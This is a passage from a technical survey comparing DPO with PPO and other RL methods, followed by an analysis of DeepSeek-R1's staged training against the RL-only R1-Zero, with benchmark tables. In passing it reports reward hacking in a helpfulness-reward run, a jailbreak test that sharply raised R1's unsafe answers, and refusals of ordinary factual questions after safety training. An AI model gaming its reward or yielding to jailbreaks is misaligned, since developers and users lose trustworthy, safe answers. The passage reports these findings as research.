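The dialogue experiment used 170,000 conversations from Anthropic in which people had marked the more helpful or harmless of two replies. No SFT model was available, so the team trained Pythia-2.8B on the chosen replies and used the result as the reference model. GPT-4 then compared each method's replies with the chosen replies in the test set. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose replies beat the chosen ones. It matched or exceeded best-of-128, a compute-intensive method that samples 128 replies and returns the one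 a reward model scores highest.

GPT-4's judgments were sometimes wrong here too. For the question "what is 7 plus 2", it rated the dataset's answer of 11 above DPO's rambling but correct answer of 9.

The dialogue test also had no working PPO model for comparison. The team tried a publicly available one trained on the same data but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia-2.8B, so they treated best-of-128 as a rough substitute for PPO. Only the sentiment and summarization tasks therefore compared DPO with PPO directly, and later studies with better-tuned PPO have generally found that PPO performs slightly better.

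## DPO compared with training against a separate reward model

DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, while RL with a separate reward model keeps sampling new ones. DPO also relies on its implicit reward, which may rank unfamiliar answers less well than a separate reward model does. Because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, training can make the chosen answer less likely. Most controlled comparisons favor RL, often by a small margin, and much of that margin seems to come from fresh samples and better-matched data rather than from the DPO loss.

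### PPO and DPO on the same preferences

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, started from a 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model after SFT. On each of five preference datasets, they separately ran DPO on the pairs and PPO against a reward model fitted to the same pairs. PPO had the higher average score across 11 benchmarks with every dataset, by 0.1 to 1.2 points, and its mean lead was 0.7 points.

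The results for single skills are less uniform. PPO's 2.9-point lead in coding held on every dataset, and on three of them DPO left the model worse at coding than before. PPO's 2.3-point lead in safety came entirely from one dataset, Chatbot Arena, where DPO cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 and PPO cut it to 79.4. DPO led by 2.5 points in truthfulness.

The choice of preference data affected scores far more than the choice between DPO and PPO. When Ivison and colleagues ran DPO on 14 datasets, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. A developer with poor preference data would probably gain more from replacing it than from switching to PPO.

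Xu, Fu and colleagues found larger gaps in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), but also showed how much PPO depends on tuning. After SFT, their 34-billion-parameter Code Llama solved 38.6% of introductory programming problems in the APPS benchmark within five attempts. A basic PPO setup lowered that to 18.0%. With normalized advantages, much larger batches and a reference model that is slowly updated toward the policy, PPO reached 44.4%. A version of DPO trained on the model's own programs scored 34.2%, between the two PPO results.

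On the harder CodeContests problems, PPO raised the success rate from 15.2% to 22.4%, while the DPO model solved no problems and wrote meaningless code fragments. DPO trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, while PPO trained on programs the model wrote itself, so the gap can't be attributed to the loss alone. The comparison also doesn't measure the value of a learned reward model, because PPO's reward came directly from the test cases.

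### Fresh samples with the same loss

Preference pairs cover only a few of the answers a policy could give, and the DPO loss puts no direct limit on the others. Xu and colleagues showed this in a toy setting with eight prompts and eight possible answers. DPO raised the probability of one answer missing from the preference data from 0.11 to 0.23. A reward model trained on the same data also gave some missing answers too high a score, but PPO kept their probability low because its KL penalty applies to whatever the policy samples.

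The usual reply is online DPO, in which the developer samples new answers from the policy, has a reward model or another judge pick a better and a worse one, and applies the ordinary DPO loss to the new pairs. Iterated DPO repeats this in rounds, with the latest policy as the new reference model. A comparison of online and offline DPO holds the loss constant, so any difference in results must come from the data.

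Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, made this comparison with Pythia models and human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. Offline DPO trained directly on these preference pairs. For online DPO, the team fitted a reward model to the same pairs, sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the SFT model, and paired the highest-scoring summary with the lowest-scoring one. Both versions started from the same checkpoint and used the same settings and number of gradient steps.

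With GPT-4o as judge, online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when the team used only part of the data. Without new human judgments, online DPO also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, and improved it more than a second pass of offline DPO did.

This gap is puzzling, because a reward model can't contain more information about human preferences than the pairs it was trained on. Swamy and colleagues prove that if policies and reward models can represent the same set of rewards, and training finds the exact optimum, both methods produce the same policy. They also found that nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO barely changed the win rate, so more data for the optimizer doesn't explain the gap.

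Another of their experiments suggests that how well the pairs match the policy is part of the explanation. The human-labeled pairs compared summaries from many models. When the team replaced them with pairs written by the SFT model and labeled by GPT-4o, offline DPO did about as well as online DPO from the same starting point. But GPT-4o was also the judge, so offline DPO had the advantage of learning directly from the judge's verdicts. Adding a round of online DPO after offline DPO still helped, perhaps because the policy's answers had by then moved away from the original pairs.

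Xu and colleagues also found that better-matched data helped when they trained Llama 2 7B to prefer safe answers. In the table, helpfulness is scored relative to an existing model, Beaver, and higher is better.

| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO after general SFT | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further SFT on safe answers from the preference data | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs in which both answers were unsafe | 80.8% | 2.46 |
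| The same, without pairs in which both answers were safe | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterated DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO after general SFT | 99.5% | 1.69 |

The DPO loss was the same in the first five rows, so the rise from 55.4% to 99.9% came from changes to the starting model and the preference pairs. But the model learned helpfulness from the pairs of two safe answers, and removing them made it much less helpful. Iterated DPO matched PPO on safety but not on helpfulness. On a general dialogue dataset, iteration closed about 63% of the gap between DPO and PPO, measured by a reward model that neither method used in training.

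Online DPO brings back some of the work that offline DPO avoids. It samples answers during training, and it also needs a reward model unless a program or an outside model can judge those answers. It still doesn't need PPO's value model.

### How well the implicit reward ranks unfamiliar answers

A DPO policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, so it gives too little probability to any good answer that this reward scores too low.

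In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same six language models, which had 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same pairs of answers and loss. The explicit model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, while the implicit model computes its score token by token. The table shows how often each ranked the better of two answers first.

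| Training pairs | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same answers paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Math | Held-out math | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Math | Math from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Math | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward is weakest on familiar content in new wording. In a simpler test, the chosen answers agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Both explicit and implicit reward models ranked the original answers perfectly. When the answers were paraphrased, the explicit models still ranked them perfectly, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

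This happens because tokens compete for probability. If training makes "Yes" more likely as the first word of an answer, other ways of agreeing, such as "Certainly", can become less likely. Making "No" less likely can likewise make other ways of disagreeing more likely. The explicit reward model's score depends instead on its internal representation, which tends to be similar for answers with similar meanings, so what it learns about one wording carries over to another.

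The result is reversed in the third row of the table, where the implicit reward, after training on chat, was 10 points more accurate than the separate reward model on math and code. Razin and colleagues leave the reason as an open question. The evidence therefore shows that the implicit reward is weaker on new wording, but not that it is weaker on everything unfamiliar.

Swamy and colleagues also found that a separate reward model ranked held-out summaries better than DPO's implicit reward, but they propose a different explanation. They argue that judging an answer is often easier than writing one, so the reward model has a simpler task to learn. RL then searches only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while offline DPO has to find a good policy among all policies.

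If this is right, online training should stop helping when judging is no easier than writing, and they tested that in two ways. When summaries were only two words long, online DPO beat offline DPO by at most about 1 point. When the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human summary, online DPO did no better than offline DPO. A model has to know the human summary to judge by that measure, and if it knows the summary, it could write it out.

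Razin and colleagues dispute that this explains the difference in ranking accuracy. They trained models to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find in general. The implicit reward models ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit ones, but could not write a single correct route. An implicit reward model can therefore learn to judge answers without learning to write them. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of writing may still explain why policies trained with RL and DPO differ.

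A reward model that ranks responses more accurately doesn't necessarily produce a better policy. Ivison and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on a wider mix of data, which raised its RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8. But when they used it to train a policy with PPO, the policy's average score was slightly lower, at 61.6 instead of 62.2. A 70-billion-parameter reward model raised the policy's accuracy on GSM8K from 53% to 58%, but raised its average score only from 62.2 to 62.8.

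Some of DPO's errors come from the loss itself, as in the one-parameter example described earlier from Gopalan and colleagues, where three answers had rewards of 2, 3 and 1. Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable correction to each answer's implicit reward during training. A penalty restricts the corrections to ones that, to a first approximation, would not change the best policy under RL.

In the example, this rule requires equal corrections for the first two answers. With $\beta$ at 1, setting the policy's parameter $\theta$ to −0.5 gives implicit rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0, up to a constant. Adding corrections of 2.5, 2.5 and 1 gives 2, 3 and 1. The policy can then fit every comparison while moving in the right direction, regardless of which pairs are most common in the data. The probability of the best answer rises from 33% to about 51%, and the average reward rises from 2 to 2.2.

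AuxDPO also outperformed DPO on a real model, Llama 3.1 8B. The model scored 25.4% on the MMLU-Pro knowledge test before training. After training on the same general preference pairs, it scored 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. Gopalan and colleagues did not run RL on these models, so the result doesn't show how much AuxDPO would narrow the gap between DPO and PPO.

### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

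In the earlier worked example, the reference model gave the chosen and rejected answers log-probabilities of −40 and −38, and training moved them to −38 and −41. Values of −42 and −45 would give the same loss of 0.474, because the gap between the two log-probabilities is still 3. But the chosen answer would be about a seventh as likely as under the reference model, instead of about 7 times as likely.

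Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. Since probabilities sum to 1, other answers must become more likely, and the loss doesn't determine which ones. This is harmless if those answers mean the same as the chosen answer. When the team trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but variants such as "yes" replaced it. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply.

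These runs used a single prompt and one-token answers, so long texts and conflicting examples can't be the cause. According to the paper's analysis, the cause is how the network represents tokens. Each token has a vector, and an update changes a token's score roughly in proportion to how well its vector lines up with the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector.

A simplified one-dimensional example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the chosen response, "No", is at −1, the rejected response, "Never", is at −2, and "Yes" is at +1. The chosen vector minus the rejected one is −1 − (−2) = +1. A step in that direction changes the score of "No" by −1, "Never" by −2 and "Yes" by +1. The score of "No" rises relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but the score of "Yes" rises relative to both.

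The same thing can happen with full answers if the chosen and rejected ones are too similar. Razin and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. The model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a judge model preferred refusals. Because the model was already fairly safe, both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. After DPO, its refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%, although refusing was the only goal of the training. The rate for the smaller Gemma 2B fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

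Displacement occurred in this experiment even though the pairs were sampled from the starting model. Continuing to sample during training might prevent it, but the paper didn't test this. In RL or repeated rounds of online DPO, the policy would begin to produce the harmful answers as they became more likely, and a good reward model could then give them low scores.

One remedy changes the loss by adding an SFT term for the chosen answer:

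$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_c).$$

In the worked example with $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is now 0.4 higher for log-probabilities of −42 and −45 than for −38 and −41, because the chosen answer's log-probability is 4 lower. In the refusal experiment, adding an SFT term prevented the drop.

Filtering the preference pairs raised the refusal rate more than adding the SFT term did. Razin and colleagues scored each pair by how similar the model's internal representations of the two answers were, which takes one pass over the dataset, and trained on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but the refusal rate fell when they kept more.

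Displacement is therefore a weakness of the DPO loss, and the choice of pairs can trigger or prevent it. It may often be harmless in general chat training, where DPO has a good record. The risk is greater when training a behavior the model already shows most of the time, because many pairs built from its own samples then contain nearly identical answers.

### Cost and model size

*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) compared DPO with GRPO for training code verifiers, models that judge programs without running them. Each verifier saw two to five programs, exactly one of which passed every test, and had to reason about them and pick the correct one. Test results supplied the labels for both methods, so neither needed a learned reward model. The study also tested batch-online GRPO, which makes several updates on each batch of samples before drawing new ones. All methods made the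 same number of updates.

The table shows average accuracy over four test sets and the cost of one training step. Guessing would average 32.1%. DPO's cost includes creating its preference pairs.

| Method | Accuracy, 1.5 billion parameters | Cost | Accuracy, 14 billion parameters | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 21.1% | $5.95 | 73.9% | $7.09 |
| Batch-online GRPO | 39.0% | $4.32 | 75.3% | $31.14 |
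| GRPO | 44.4% | $7.81 | 80.5% | $36.99 |

DPO failed at the smaller model size, largely because only 43% of the model's outputs contained a readable verdict. At the larger size, it came within 7 points of GRPO at about a fifth of the cost. On the hardest test set, where the wrong programs were nearly correct, the two scored about the same, with 67.6% for DPO and 66.8% for GRPO.

The middle row helps separate the effect of the loss from the effect of newer samples. At 14 billion parameters, batch-online GRPO scored only 1.4 points higher than DPO, although it had both a different loss and newer samples. Most of GRPO's lead appeared only when every update used fresh samples. Venkatkrishna and colleagues note that other researchers have found batch-online training as good as fully online training on math problems, so the benefit of using fresh samples for every update may depend on the task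 and the training recipe.

These results may not carry over to writing code, where a model has to produce a whole program rather than choose one. But they suggest that DPO benefits from training on rejected answers. In the same study, a method that sampled from the current model but trained only on its correct answers scored about 12.6 points below GRPO at every size. For the largest verifiers, leaving out wrong answers lowered scores more than leaving out fresh samples from the current model.

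## DeepSeek-R1: alternating stages compared with RL alone

DeepSeek-R1 is the model people most often cite as evidence for alternating SFT and RL. DeepSeek released it in January 2025 together with R1-Zero, which started from the same base model but was trained only with RL. R1 is much better at programming, following instructions and writing answers that judges like. The two are close on competition mathematics, and R1-Zero is ahead on one contest and on hard science questions. R1 was also trained with data and kinds of reward that R1-Zero didn't get, so its lead can't be credited to the alternation alone.

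### R1-Zero

Both models start from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. To make R1-Zero, DeepSeek ran GRPO on it for 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 questions with 16 sampled answers per question, so the model generated about 5.3 million answers. The questions covered mathematics, programming, science and logic. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to check automatically.

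The reward came entirely from rules. One rule checked the final answer or ran the code against test cases, and another checked that the model had put its reasoning between the required tags. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models at this stage because of reward hacking, in which a policy learns to score highly by exploiting flaws in the reward without giving better answers. The prompt asked for reasoning followed by an answer but didn't tell the model to reflect or try alternative approaches.

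R1-Zero's pass@1 on AIME 2024, a competition for American high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. On the MATH dataset, accuracy on the easier problems reached 90% to 95% early in training, and accuracy on the hardest rose from about 55% to 90%. The answers became much longer, and words such as "mistake", "verify" and "however" became five to seven times as frequent. The word "wait" hardly appeared at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. A large base model can therefore learn long, self-correcting reasoning without an SFT stage.

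The base model had probably been trained on such reasoning already, though. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the *Nature* version of the paper, acknowledges that the pre-training data contained many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, and a good deal of worked reasoning. DeepSeek therefore also applied about 10,000 RL updates to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. RL still helped without that exposure, but the final score was far lower.

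The size and quality of the base model matter too. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that early attempts with 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models produced no meaningful improvement on AIME. As their answers grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves. Qwen2-Math-7B also has 7 billion parameters but specializes in mathematics, so it may have solved enough problems at the start to give GRPO correct answers to reinforce.

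R1-Zero was unpleasant to use because its text was hard to read, it mixed languages within an answer, and it gave only a bare result after its reasoning. DeepSeek thinks the language mixing may come from a base model trained mostly on Chinese and English. R1-Zero also had no training in writing, conversation or any other task without a checkable answer.

### The four stages of R1

DeepSeek designed R1 to fix these faults and, if possible, improve reasoning. The team named the intermediate versions and tested them separately.

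| Stage | Training | What it was meant to repair | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold-start SFT | Thousands of edited reasoning examples | Unreadable reasoning and an unstable start to RL | Dev1 |
| Reasoning RL | R1-Zero's procedure plus a reward for keeping to one language | Weaker reasoning after the small SFT stage, and mixed languages | Dev2 |
| Second SFT | About 800,000 examples, a fifth of them on general tasks | Weak writing, factual answers and other general skills | Dev3 |
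| Final RL | 1,700 steps, with preference rewards only in the last 400 | Answers that were not helpful or harmless enough | R1 |

For the cold start, DeepSeek sampled multiple R1-Zero answers to each of several thousand prompts and kept those with a correct result and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a more conversational style. A language model then rewrote the rest, using these as examples, and people checked its work. DeepSeek-V3, the company's general chat model built on the same base, translated the reasoning into the language of the question and added a readable summary.

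Programming examples needed reliable tests, which the original contest sites don't publish, so DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generate test cases. DeepSeek then discarded any tests that known correct solutions failed, and from the rest it selected tests that caught known wrong solutions.

DeepSeek says it added the cold start mainly for product reasons. Users tend to like reasoning in the first person, so R1 often writes "I" where R1-Zero writes "we" or uses no pronoun. The company warns that this style can lead users to trust the model more than they should. It also wanted the cold start to prevent an unstable early phase of RL. R1-Zero, which had no cold start, mixed languages, but its AIME accuracy improved steadily throughout training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore overgeneralizes when it describes RL without a cold start as unstable and prone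 to degenerate output.

In the first RL stage, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward to the accuracy reward. The language-consistency reward is the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language. If a correct answer is worth 1, a correct answer with 90% of its reasoning in the target language scores 1.9, and a wrong answer with all of its reasoning in the target language scores 1.

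DeepSeek tested the language reward on a 7-billion-parameter model that it had already trained on R1's data. Without the reward, language consistency fell gradually over about 5,000 steps. With it, consistency stayed stable, mathematics scores were about the same and programming scores were slightly lower. Some of the difference between R1 and R1-Zero could therefore come from this reward rather than from SFT. R1 is almost a hundred times larger than the model tested, so the test is weak evidence of the size of the effect in R1.

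After the first RL stage converged, DeepSeek used rejection sampling on Dev2 to create data for the second SFT stage. It also removed reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, which left about 600,000 examples. Some came from questions that no simple rule could grade, so DeepSeek used DeepSeek-V3 to compare the model's answers with reference answers.

Another 200,000 or so examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and many of them came from DeepSeek-V3's SFT data. These general examples averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with 6,100 for mathematics. They made up 22% of the examples but only about 6% of the tokens.

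DeepSeek argues that SFT is indispensable for tasks such as creative writing and open-ended questions, which have no reliable reward, because RL alone would risk reward hacking. This is a good reason to include SFT on general data at some stage, but not a reason to do it after a round of RL, since DeepSeek could have put the general examples in the cold start.

The last stage used rules to grade reasoning and learned reward models to grade everything else. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, so that it would interfere less with the reasoning, while the harmlessness model scored the whole response. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 steps because longer training on them can lead to reward hacking. In one run of about 700 steps with the helpfulness model, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell on problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming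 site.

The safety part of this training lowered R1's score on a test of short factual questions in Chinese. R1 scored 63.7%, below DeepSeek-V3's 68.0%, mainly because it refused to answer some questions. DeepSeek says R1 would have scored over 70% without the safety training.

It is unclear how much the final stage improved safety. When DeepSeek added jailbreak instructions to its own safety questions, the share of unsafe answers rose from 25.2% to 85.9% for R1 and from 17.6% to 36.4% for DeepSeek-V3, both without the external filter the company uses in its own service. DeepSeek ran this test on finished models, not on Dev3, so it doesn't show whether R1 would have been easier to jailbreak without the final stage.

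### What the second SFT stage started from

DeepSeek reports that for the second SFT stage, the team went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base and trained it on the new data. The *Nature* supplement confirms that both SFT stages started from the base model and ran for two to three passes over their data. Wang and colleagues instead write that DeepSeek applied the second stage to the checkpoint from the first RL stage, while *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of R1's reasoning, calls it a "re-start".

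DeepSeek set aside Dev2's weights and kept only its answers, so the whole first round served to produce training data. The weights of the finished R1 went through one SFT stage, then one RL stage. R1's training alternates only in the sense that each SFT stage used answers from a model that had been through RL.

The size of the cold-start set is also in dispute. Lambert puts it at more than 100,000 samples, while DeepSeek writes of "thousands". Part of the discrepancy may come from counting prompts rather than examples, because DeepSeek collected thousands of prompts and sampled several answers to each. Its programming prompts came from 5,151 Codeforces problems and 2,504 AtCoder problems. DeepSeek gives no exact total, but it says the long worked examples also number in the thousands, so its documents don't support a figure above 100,000.

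### Scores after each stage

DeepSeek tested R1-Zero, the three intermediate versions and R1 on the same benchmarks. The scores below are percentages, except for the Codeforces rating, which works like a chess rating.

| Ability and benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics: AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Competition mathematics: CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
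| Graduate-level science: GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Broad knowledge: MMLU-Pro | 68.9 | 74.1 | 83.8 | 83.1 | 84.0 |
| Programming contests: Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| Programming problems: LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Editing code: Aider-Polyglot | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| Following format instructions: IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
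| Preference, judged by GPT-4: AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Preference, judged by GPT-4: ArenaHard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Dev1 and Dev3 were each trained starting from the base model, so the columns don't show a single model's progress. Dev1's 59.0% on AIME is a gain of 43 points over the base model's 15.6%, though it is 19 points below R1-Zero's score. SFT on a few thousand edited examples thus produced about 70% of the improvement that R1-Zero achieved over 10,400 RL steps, but only because R1-Zero was already available to generate those examples.

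Dev3's result is more surprising. It had no RL on its own weights, yet it scored 78.1% on AIME, 4 points higher than Dev2, which generated its reasoning data. This may be because only correct answers were selected, so Dev3 wasn't trained on Dev2's mistakes. The larger and broader set of questions may also have helped.

On AIME, R1's lead over R1-Zero is too small to mean much. The 2024 contest has 30 problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points, so a lead of 1.9 points is less than one problem. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per problem, which reduces random variation from sampling but not from the contest's choice of problems. When only each model's most common answer to each problem is scored, both models get 26 of the 30 problems right (86.7%).

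In the January 2025 version of the paper, R1-Zero scored 71.0% on AIME, almost 9 points below R1. The revised version reports 77.9% for R1-Zero and leaves R1's score unchanged, which narrows the gap to about 2 points. The first version therefore makes the evidence for the extra stages look much stronger than the revised figures do.

On CNMO 2024, a Chinese olympiad for high school students, R1-Zero leads by 9.3 points. The base model's training data ends in July 2024, before the contest took place, so the models are less likely to have seen its problems than those of AIME 2024, though this is only one contest. On GPQA Diamond, R1-Zero leads by 4.3 points, and DeepSeek marks its score as statistically significant.

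DeepSeek's *Nature* supplement gives a possible reason for these losses: SFT may hinder a model from finding good ways to reason, because answers written by people often leave out reflection and checking. R1's cold-start examples came from R1-Zero, but people and another model then edited them to look more natural. The language reward and a shorter period of RL are also possible causes, and the results can't separate the three.

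The staged model's advantage in reasoning is clearest in programming. On the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, the success rate rose from 17.1% for R1-Zero to 23.2%, 30.4% and 33.2% for the three intermediate versions and 34.4% for R1. Every version solved nearly all the easy problems. The Codeforces rating also rose at each stage, but almost half of the total gain came in the final one, when the overall LiveCodeBench score rose by only 1.3 points. It is hard to know why one programming score rose so much in that stage and the other so little.

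R1-Zero's weak formatting may account for some of the gap. It scored 12.2% on Aider-Polyglot, which requires the model to submit its changes in a specific format, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 49.6%. But the two models scored about the same on SWE-bench Verified, which tests them on repairing real software problems (43.2% for R1-Zero and 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3).

R1 follows instructions much better than R1-Zero, but about two-thirds of the gain appeared in Dev1, after the first SFT stage. DeepSeek-V3, which had a more conventional round of post-training on the same base model, scored 86.1% on IF-Eval, slightly higher than R1. This part of R1's lead over R1-Zero therefore mostly reflects R1-Zero's lack of any training in following instructions.

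On the two preference tests, by contrast, R1 also beat DeepSeek-V3, by 17.6 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 6.8 on ArenaHard. The largest gain after the cold start came in the final stage, when DeepSeek began rewarding answers that people would prefer.

### Whether the alternation caused the gains

The fairest comparison in the table is between R1-Zero and Dev2, because DeepSeek used the same RL procedure for both and added only the cold start and the language reward for Dev2. Dev2 scored 3.9 points lower on AIME, 14.2 lower on CNMO and 5.1 lower on GPQA Diamond. It scored 13.5 points higher on LiveCodeBench and 25.4 higher on IF-Eval, and its Codeforces rating was 243 points higher. This doesn't fit Raschka's reading of R1 as a clear demonstration that SFT followed by RL is better, since the better choice for this base model depended on the ability being tested.

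Comparing Dev2 with R1 comes closer to testing the second round. R1 scores higher on every benchmark in the table, though by less than a point on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. But the second round also added several hundred thousand new examples, general tasks, questions that rules couldn't grade, learned reward models and 1,700 more RL steps. DeepSeek doesn't report a version of Dev2 that continued with RL on the same material instead of going back to SFT.

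Such a version is needed to interpret the preference scores. R1's AlpacaEval score rose by 25.5 points in the stage that introduced preference rewards. If DeepSeek had applied those rewards directly to Dev2 for 400 steps, with no second SFT stage, the score might have risen by a similar amount. It might also have risen less, because Dev2 had far less training on general tasks. The published runs don't show which would have happened.

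Training R1-Zero, the RL-only model, took 101,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. Creating R1's SFT data took 5,000 and training R1 took 41,000, together less than half as much. But R1's cold start depended on R1-Zero's answers, and including R1-Zero's training brings R1's total to 147,000 GPU-hours, about 45% more than R1-Zero alone.

The first way of counting suggests that staging has an advantage. Once one RL run has found good ways to reason, SFT can pass them to a fresh model with little compute, and later RL can start from there. A developer deciding how to use a fixed budget from the beginning should count the second way, but DeepSeek never gave R1-Zero the additional 45%. R1-Zero might have improved with it, since raising the limit on answer length still helped as late as step 8,200.

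DeepSeek's conclusion is fairly cautious. The January version notes that the cold start gave better performance than R1-Zero and adds, "We believe the iterative training is a better way for reasoning models." The results make that belief reasonable for a general-purpose assistant but give it little support for mathematics and science alone.

### Distillation compared with RL on a smaller model

DeepSeek also tested whether a smaller model should go through RL itself or learn from R1's training data. It trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters, with RL only. That copy trained for more than 10,000 steps with 512 answers per step, so it learned from over 5 million of its own answers. DeepSeek trained another copy with two to three passes of SFT on the 800,000 examples from R1's second SFT stage, with no RL. The table shows pass@1.

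| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| SFT on R1's data | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

The SFT copy scored higher than the RL-only copy on all four benchmarks, by nearly 26 points on AIME. The RL-only copy performed about as well as QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's reasoning model of the same size. DeepSeek concluded that RL on small models takes enormous computing power and may still not match distillation.

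That advice is useful to anyone with access to a stronger model's answers, but the two copies didn't have equal data. The SFT copy learned from full solutions by a model about twenty times its size, which DeepSeek had first trained with RL. A developer whose model is the strongest available has no stronger model to learn from, and DeepSeek writes that further progress may still require stronger base models and more RL.

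Dev3 is essentially the same experiment on a larger model. DeepSeek trained it on the same examples as the 32-billion-parameter model, and it scored 78.1% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the smaller model. The second SFT stage can therefore be seen as distillation from Dev2 into a fresh copy of Dev2's base model.

In the January version, DeepSeek says it found "significant further gains" from applying RL to the distilled models, but it gives no scores and leaves the subject to other researchers. Of the missing results, these scores would be the most useful for the question of stages, because they would show how much one round of RL after SFT adds to SFT alone on a smaller model.

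### Reproducing the pipeline

R1 has had more outside scrutiny than most models. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper in September 2025. Reviewers can find gaps in an account of a training run, but they don't normally repeat the run. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that the paper's supplementary material disclosed the training cost for the first time. It was the equivalent of $294,000, in addition to roughly $6 million for the base model.

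The weights of R1-Zero and R1 are public, as is code for running them. The training data is the main obstacle to an exact reproduction. The revised paper says DeepSeek is releasing its SFT and RL data, but has "xxx" in place of the address. During peer review, the company supplied the data as an attachment. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives DeepSeek 0 on disclosure of how it acquired its data. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* notes that the exact composition of the cold-start set is unknown.

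These gaps are part of a wider complaint about papers from AI companies. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, by an AI governance researcher who wrote a critical commentary on the *Nature* article, calls for mandatory, structured documentation of data and for independent audits. For R1, such documentation would help other teams find out whether the gains came from the order of the stages or from the examples DeepSeek chose.

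Other developers have taken up parts of the recipe. Lambert says the training of Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models mirrored it, and DeepSeek cites several later projects, including one from Hugging Face, as following its work on RL without SFT. A second company's success with the stages is evidence that they work on another base model, but to show that they work better than RL alone, the company would also have to train an RL-only version with comparable data and compute.

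A team could run a narrower test of this by continuing RL from the public R1-Zero weights for another 46,000 GPU-hours, the amount DeepSeek spent on R1 and its SFT data. That would cost about $92,000 at DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. The team would have to assemble its own questions, and add general tasks and preference rewards to match R1's training. If the model still fell well short of R1 on programming and instruction following, the case for returning to SFT would be much stronger.

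## Olmo 3: DPO as a stage between SFT and RL

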